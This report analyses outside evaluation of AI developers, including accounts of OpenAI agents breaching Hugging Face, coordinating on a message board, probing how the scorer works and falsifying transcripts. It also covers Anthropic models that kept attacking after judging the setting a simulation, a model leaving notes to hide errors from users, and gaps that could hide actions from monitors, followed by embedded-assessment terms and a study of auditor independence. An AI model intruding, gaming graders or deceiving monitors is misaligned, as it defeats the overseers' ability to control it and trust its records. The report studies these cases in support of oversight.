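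OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on August 26. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood wrote the METR report.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Teams from across the company, with the security firm CrowdStrike and outside lawyers | Three researchers |
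| Time | More than five weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Period covered | April to late July | June 26 to July 13, with almost all records from July 7 or later |
| Records | Its own network logs, message board, transcripts and training runs | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Main findings | How the agents broke in, which warnings staff missed and how training had encouraged the behavior | How the agents cooperated, what they were trying to achieve and how they falsified records |

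OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. It also traced the behavior to training. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the agent for the result. This sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

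The outside researchers showed how large and organized the activity was. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked ruining their own exercises by running experiments to gather information for the group. The researchers also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

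OpenAI itself had found the message board and, according to Fortune (2026), first described it at a security conference on August 5. The outside evaluators worked out in detail what the agents had used it for.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the exercises. METR and Redwood concluded that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already discovered how to generate the flag for any exercise, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI was not running such a check.

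The outsiders' explanation fits this sequence better, since agents that could already generate the flags had little use for stolen ones. It also suggests a different remedy, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not deter an agent looking for a way to fool the scorer.

The accounts also seem to conflict on whether the agents corrupted OpenAI's records. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and Redwood found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they examined. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST", the output of a hidden command.

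Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record. OpenAI might also have meant that no agent later changed its transcript, and the outside evaluators found no successful case of that either. All the falsified entries they found were small tests. OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, because it now relies heavily on monitoring what its agents do and think. METR and Redwood could not ask about it before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report.

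### What the outsiders could not check

OpenAI itself reported the most damaging facts about its conduct. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed unauthorized internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5 they found that Artifactory had been compromised at the administrator level, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

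Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these missed signals, but METR and Redwood could not assess them. Their agreement with OpenAI set seven questions, mostly about the models' behavior, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. Oversight therefore overlapped on what the agents did, but not on whether OpenAI's staff responded properly. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, though it was OpenAI's adviser.

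The outside evaluators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the research model that led the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to that model and said its own researchers could not use it either. The evaluators had to rely on OpenAI's word for some important facts, such as whether the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign that it was wrong.

The three researchers could also read only a fraction of the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the small chunks of text that models process). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

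GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have. A second opinion from another company's model would reduce the risk of a shared blind spot, if the developer let that model see the transcripts.

### How the evidence grew

At first, OpenAI gave the outsiders about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day of their first visit.

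On their second visit, the outside evaluators tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. They already had some of these. The researchers could now trace 93 of 100 random messages to a specific action, and six more to a likely author. They didn't learn that agents had falsified some of the records until this third visit.

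Coverage matters because evaluators who receive only some of the transcripts can miss all the worrying ones. Suppose three agents did something especially worrying, and each agent's transcript had a 30% chance of reaching the evaluators. The chance that they would see none of the three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If each transcript had a 95% chance, the chance of missing all three would be about one in 8,000.

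This assumes that the missing transcripts are a random selection, but OpenAI chose the early ones by searching for signs of intrusion. That is a sensible way to study a break-in, but it is likely to leave out agents that behaved badly in other ways, so a developer's selection can mislead even if the developer hides nothing.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop an activity after an incident, which might have helped in June, when on-call staff let the test continue.

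It is hard to credit the outside evaluators with these changes. OpenAI began containing the problem on July 20, more than a week before they arrived, and its repairs were outside their scope. The company says their work informed its analysis but does not credit them with any particular safeguard.

### Anthropic's fourth incident

Anthropic's experience is better evidence that outside scrutiny can change what a developer does. The company's search in July found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, staff discovered a set that the July search had missed. Anthropic found a fourth break-in among them, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

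That break-in happened in January. The earliest previously known incident was in April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months rather than three. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

METR did not discover the fourth incident, and Anthropic might eventually have found it without METR. But preparing records for an outside evaluator forced Anthropic's staff to ask whether the records were complete, which an internal team has less reason to do once it has announced its findings.

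Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When staff edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic reached this less comfortable conclusion through its own research, so a developer can sometimes correct itself without outsiders.

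Since then Anthropic has added tests that imitate the incidents, improved its monitoring and set requirements for partners that test models without the usual cyber safeguards. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it reads a model's reasoning and Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the attack as a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in tests.

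METR's agreement to investigate the incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. METR could therefore check the search that found the fourth case and Anthropic's new explanation.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's two November 2026 reports address a different question, which is how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees.

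METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An internal team might hesitate to reach that conclusion, since crossing a threshold can create extra work.

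Readers cannot easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster too.

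His reason is serious, because the evidence could well be dangerous as well as commercially valuable. But the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's view on the threshold suggests that it was. In response, McCandlish promised a company report on how Anthropic measures up to its policy, along with new safety measures.

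### Do outsiders improve compliance?

Outside evaluators clearly bring more problems to light. The evidence that they make developers break fewer limits is much thinner.

The best evidence that outside evaluation helps comes from Anthropic. It fixed some of the monitoring weaknesses that METR found in March, and it discovered the January break-in while preparing for METR's investigation. Both made later breaches easier to catch, but neither shows that Anthropic has had fewer of them.

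OpenAI's record is less encouraging. METR warned in May that agents were exploiting gaps in monitoring. In July OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning still concentrated on internal coding, but the Hugging Face attack began in a research test. The limit failed again with the September escape, which came after the investigation and many of the repairs, although OpenAI noticed much faster.

These cases cannot show whether outside evaluators made a difference, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Companies also tend to invite outsiders after an incident, when the companies would be making changes anyway. A developer could run a fairer test by letting outsiders examine a random half of its high-risk research projects for a year, then comparing the number of later breaches in each half. This comparison would underestimate the effect if staff on the other projects also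 became more careful.

A more basic objection is that developers choose what outsiders see. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators worry about developers influencing reviews by limiting publication and controlling information. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions and supplied the records. It could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

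Developers can influence outside reviews in subtler ways than redaction. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

Outside reviews still have value despite this strong objection. At OpenAI, the outside reviewers measured how much of the evidence was missing, reported the gap in their drafts and eventually received nearly all of the evidence. Other evaluators could measure such gaps by tracing a random sample of events through the records. If they published the share they could find, a developer that supplied only a third of the evidence would have to explain why.

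This would not help with questions a developer rules out altogether. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, seeing complete transcripts or test environments, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. In the Hugging Face case, METR could interview staff and eventually saw nearly complete transcripts, but it could not run the main model, and its remit did not cover how the behavior arose in training. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, which should let them choose more of the evidence.

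## Who sets the terms for evaluators working inside a developer?

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessments, whatever its rivals did. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei considers embedded evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On the same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators "employee-like access."

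That would be a large change for OpenAI, which had given METR and Redwood no direct access to its systems after the Hugging Face attack.

"Employee-like" is still a vague standard, since a company's employees don't all see the same things. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, define it more exactly by comparing the evaluator with employees who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. Under this definition, an evaluator studying a training run could read its records, query the model and ask the engineers about anything odd.

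### What the developers signed

Anthropic acted first, announcing on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead an embedded assessment. The announcement describes access "comparable to an employee's," which would let evaluators observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic was still working out many of the details. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

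On September 22, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

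| | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Testing models, their alignment and their safeguards | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training by examining models' inner workings |
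| **Length** | Not settled in September | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned | Unclear |
| **Staff contact** | Evaluators speak directly to employees | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI makes available | Unclear |
| **Redaction right** | Not settled in September | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavorable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
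| **Publication** | Not settled in September | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, covering released models only | Findings as the work progresses |
| **Payment** | Anthropic pays | Unclear | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Unclear |

These arrangements are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. From early December, its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access.

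METR has more freedom within a narrow area. It can set its own priorities for the training run it is studying, sample versions of the model saved during training, and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. However, thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI says the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misaligned behavior that METR proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depended on an agreement that the two had not yet reached.

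Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictated different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Some differences make sense, since someone testing OpenAI's monitoring needs different records from someone studying a model's inner workings. But when assessors negotiate separately, a concession to one doesn't automatically extend to the others. Transluce has published that it has the right to report every request OpenAI declines, and the other three assessors could reasonably ask for the same right.

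OpenAI told critics that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September.

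The reply is fair on publication and security rules, which companies and evaluators are still working out, but it is less convincing on access. OpenAI already knows what its own researchers can open, so it can define "employee-like" access without an industry standard. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions. They haven't settled the details, so the follow-up will be an early test of whether access deepens.

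### What Apollo can publish

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much a redaction right can matter. Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI and publish two reports, one on what training encourages and the other on testing, internal use and detection. Apollo will write its own conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's draft reports. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it can also withhold information before Apollo starts writing if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI may not redact or withhold material merely because it is unfavorable.

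That protection is useful but hard to enforce. Evidence of a serious failure will often contain confidential details, such as how a monitor works, so OpenAI could have both a legitimate reason to redact it and a wish to avoid embarrassment. Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. For example, Apollo might report that OpenAI's monitor misses a certain kind of behavior and disclose that it had to leave out the test results. Readers would then know that they were relying on Apollo's word for the finding.

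The attestation rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week during a training run. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

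OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule. Employees misremember, repeat rumors and describe systems they have never worked on, and a formal statement is more reliable than a casual remark. But the rule lets the company under examination decide whether to confirm an employee's account.

Much of the value of this arrangement therefore comes from the right to disclose a refusal. In a hypothetical set of 200 employee statements, 50 would damage OpenAI if confirmed. If the company declined to attest to 60% of the damaging statements and 10% of the harmless ones, it would refuse 30 damaging and 15 harmless statements. A reader who learned of a refusal could then infer a two-thirds chance that the statement was damaging, up from one quarter. The reader could not make this inference if Apollo had to keep refusals secret.

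The November terms are better for readers than earlier ones, even though critics are right about the limits on access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in July and August, separate from the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

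Transluce's publication limits are stricter than Apollo's in one respect, because it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an internal one, Transluce could not tell the public. The board's Safety and Security Committee would find out, because it will receive the unredacted findings. The restriction covers some of the models that matter most, since an unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face.

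### Does anyone check whether OpenAI keeps its promises?

Some critics argue that the four assessments leave out the main purpose of embedding evaluators. thezvi writes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI's descriptions of the work largely support this. The company says the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use." Apollo will investigate whether a model could work against its developers undetected. METR will look for misbehavior in one training run, and Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety.

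All of this concerns whether models are safe and whether OpenAI's methods work, but a company can have excellent tests and still ignore them. For example, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, but none of the four descriptions mentions checking that each review took place or that staff waited for its result.

But the critics' claim needs some qualification, because the assessors could discover a broken promise while looking for something else. Apollo will see records of when staff intervened in training and what the monitors flagged, which could show that someone ignored a warning. METR's proposed second assessment could show whether OpenAI's monitoring is as thorough as the company says. The Transluce follow-up comes closest to checking compliance, because it would examine how test results inform release decisions.

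ITPro reports that OpenAI links the program to its commitments under the White House accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. The November agreements may well satisfy that commitment. Altman's promise of employee-like access went further, and the announcement does not mention it.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture has a similar gap. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, but the tasks it lists for Accenture are testing models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Faculty could do all three without checking whether Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could add that check to the contract while the details remain open.

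### Who can talk to the evaluators

An evaluator who works only from records has to know which records to ask for. Employees can help because they remember arguments that nobody wrote down and tests that someone quietly dropped. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots."

Von Arx thinks that only two of the four assessors will be able to talk to OpenAI's employees. Apollo's researchers can speak freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Von Arx also says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

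An approved list works well enough for questions the evaluator already has, since OpenAI can supply the engineer who built the system, but it works badly for employees who want to report something. Suppose three people know about a problem and each independently has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator in private. The evaluator would hear about it 88% of the time. If having to involve the company cut each person's chance of speaking up to 10%, the evaluator would hear about it only 27% of the time.

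OpenAI employees also had a recent reason to be careful. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had all been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

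The researchers think OpenAI is abandoning its September promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." All three say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

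An outsider cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom and under which rules. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak its secrets, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. But the researchers' criticism of the November terms does not depend on why they left, because Apollo and Transluce have disclosed enough of the terms for others to judge them.

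Regardless of who was right, an employee who sees a colleague lose his job over an outside collaboration, and doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong, will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on what employees may tell embedded assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. Anthropic has moved in this direction by letting employees share confidential information under its agreement with METR on the hacking incidents.

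### How else could the terms look?

Charnock and colleagues wrote the fullest public proposal for embedded assessments. Six of their design questions concern what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect them and what they publish. The table compares their recommendations with OpenAI's November terms.

| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's November terms |
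|---|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment | Mainly alignment, with some work on monitoring |
| Access | The same as employees doing similar work, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
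| Timing | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Agreed periods |
| Protection | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal risk | Terms agreed with each assessor |
| Disclosure | Detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow redaction right | Reports from each project, with redactions |

The most worrying difference concerns the controls on AI agents, which determine what an agent can reach and whether it can get around its restrictions. None of OpenAI's descriptions of the four assessments mentions testing these controls directly. Both of its best-known escapes in 2026, in July and September, began with a weakness in a network. Better alignment tests might reveal that a model would try to escape, but someone should also test whether the controls would stop it.

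Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce has to persuade the company to release more information. Under the recommendation on access, Transluce would instead receive whatever it asked for unless OpenAI gave a specific reason to refuse. OpenAI could still protect secrets, but it could not withhold information merely because nobody had found time to consider the request.

Continuous assessment would make it harder to miss a short-lived problem. If a problem lasted two weeks and began at a random point in the year, a six-week visit would overlap with it only about 15% of the time. A visiting evaluator can still find evidence of problems that have already ended, but only if the relevant activity was recorded. A permanent evaluator would also see whether a repair still worked months later.

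Evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the people they assess. Where permanent assessment isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews that evaluators can extend, with further visits after incidents. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which could catch a developer that behaves well only when it expects a visit.

Apollo's method addresses a different question, which is how to turn access into a useful verdict. Instead of giving a general opinion on a model's safety, Apollo will test four claims that OpenAI might rely on. They concern subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer:

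1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. The model has not attempted subversion while OpenAI used it internally.
4. OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind subversion if it occurred.

The claims support one another, because a clean record during internal use means little if OpenAI could not have detected an attempt. Suppose a model made five attempts. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of catching each one, it would almost never miss all five, but with a 30% chance it would miss all five about 17% of the time, and the model's record would look clean.

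Apollo will have to explain evidence against the first two claims. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behavior from the user. Apollo and OpenAI had also found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a model that passes a test might have done so because it recognized the test. To judge the claims about training, Apollo will be able to examine code, data, the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and to question versions saved partway through.

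Testing a specific claim makes it harder for either side to be vague. If Apollo finds one clear attempt at subversion during internal use, OpenAI cannot say that its claim was true in spirit. But access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. METR and Redwood discovered the falsified transcripts at OpenAI by following unexpected evidence, which is difficult under a fixed list of claims. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to be broader.

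Apollo's method could also fill the gap in checking compliance. For instance, OpenAI could claim that its staff had followed the 30-minute rule for every serious alert since September, and give an assessor the alert records to check the claim. The public would learn more about OpenAI's conduct from the assessor's finding than from another test of whether a model can misbehave.

### What developers stand to lose

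Security is a valid reason to limit outsiders' access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that physical controls can make sensitive work safer on site than over a remote connection. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

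That experience suggests developers can tightly control buildings and devices without controlling evaluators' questions as tightly. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so OpenAI could use it to protect the model by excluding people with poor security records, or to exclude a line of inquiry, which mostly protects the company. OpenAI could address suspicions by letting Transluce publish how many people OpenAI rejected and, in general terms, why.

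Intellectual property is a harder problem. An evaluator walking around an office will overhear plans and see techniques that have nothing to do with the assessment. Evaluators also work for several developers (METR has examined models from four), and CNA reports that AI companies worry about their secrets reaching rivals.

Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, vetting them and restricting what they can take off site. Contracts could also impose cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator may not take certain jobs. OpenAI's protocols include such periods. A small field will struggle to find skilled people who can afford to wait between jobs. Even so, these measures seem better than refusing access, because they reduce the risk of leaks while still letting evaluators see the evidence.

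Developers have a stronger case for limiting assessors' access to Slack than for limiting interviews, because years of messages would expose confidential information about customers, unreleased products and personal matters as well as safety discussions. OpenAI could start by giving assessors access to the channels where staff discuss training runs and safety alerts, and let them request others.

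Legal exposure is the concern developers have least reason to advertise. An evaluator may find evidence that a company misled the public or broke the law, and a court could order the evaluator to hand over notes the company expected to remain private. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the four assessments. A written finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules could help the state's case. This gives OpenAI an incentive to favor assessments of its models over assessments of its conduct, although nothing public shows that the lawsuit influenced the scope of the four assessments.

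Clear rules can reduce the uncertainty. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive material and respond to a legal demand for documents. But no contract should promise to keep a developer's wrongdoing secret, since evaluators are sent in partly to find it, and a developer worried about what they will find has more need of an honest review.

Assessments also take time from engineers and safety staff, who might otherwise be improving safeguards. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would help. Balesni saw evaluators spend weeks bargaining over terms at OpenAI, and the burden would be much smaller if each evaluator did not have to do this.

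### Can a business partner be independent?

Even generous access is of limited value if the evaluator has reason to go easy on the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard, has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a public letter of September 18 with similar aims, signed by more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. It says that organizations embedding evaluators should meet at least three conditions:

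- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should not have other significant commercial business with those companies.
- They should not accept any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. The agreement does not seem to break the rules on ownership or on payment that depends on findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but nothing in the announcement ties the fee to a favorable result.

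The agreement fails the condition on other business. In December 2025 the companies formed an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture professionals to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture therefore helps other companies adopt the model that its subsidiary Faculty will now assess. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture's consultants could find it harder to sell their services.

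Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture can sell either company's models, so it is less likely to favor Claude over OpenAI's. But it has a commercial interest in companies trusting AI, and a report that frightened customers away from Claude might frighten some away from AI altogether.

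There is still a case for choosing Accenture. Anthropic argues that the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. Accenture would also risk its reputation with every client if it endorsed a bad assessment, and it can hire at a scale that nonprofits cannot match. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, in a field of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Continuous assessment at every major developer would require training far more evaluators.

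These advantages make Accenture a useful addition, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic could reduce it by publishing the value of its other business with Accenture, barring anyone who sells Claude from managing Faculty's assessment, and giving Faculty the right to publish without Accenture's approval. Anthropic could also ask METR to assess some of the same systems independently. If Faculty regularly missed or softened problems that METR found, the public would have evidence about whether the commercial relationship mattered.

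David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's conflict of interest is still weaker than Accenture's, because METR takes no money from the companies.

thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, so the public should give its findings less weight as evidence that OpenAI keeps to its safety limits.

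Anthropic accepts that paying evaluators directly is only a temporary answer, and says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. That would remove one source of pressure on Faculty, because Anthropic could no longer threaten its fee. But Accenture would still earn money from selling Claude, so the conflict of interest would remain until it gave up either the selling or the evaluating.

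## What happens in other industries when firms employ or pay their inspectors?

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and most companies that need an audit also pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. They had just helped create an exception for polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements.

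### Auditors paid by the plant

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimneys, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

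The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

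| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew about | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers used these results to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

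Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants under the ordinary rules, without warning the auditors. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, and had placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The researchers found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

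The next table covers all the pollutants together and follows from the researchers' estimates.

| Share of pollution readings | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

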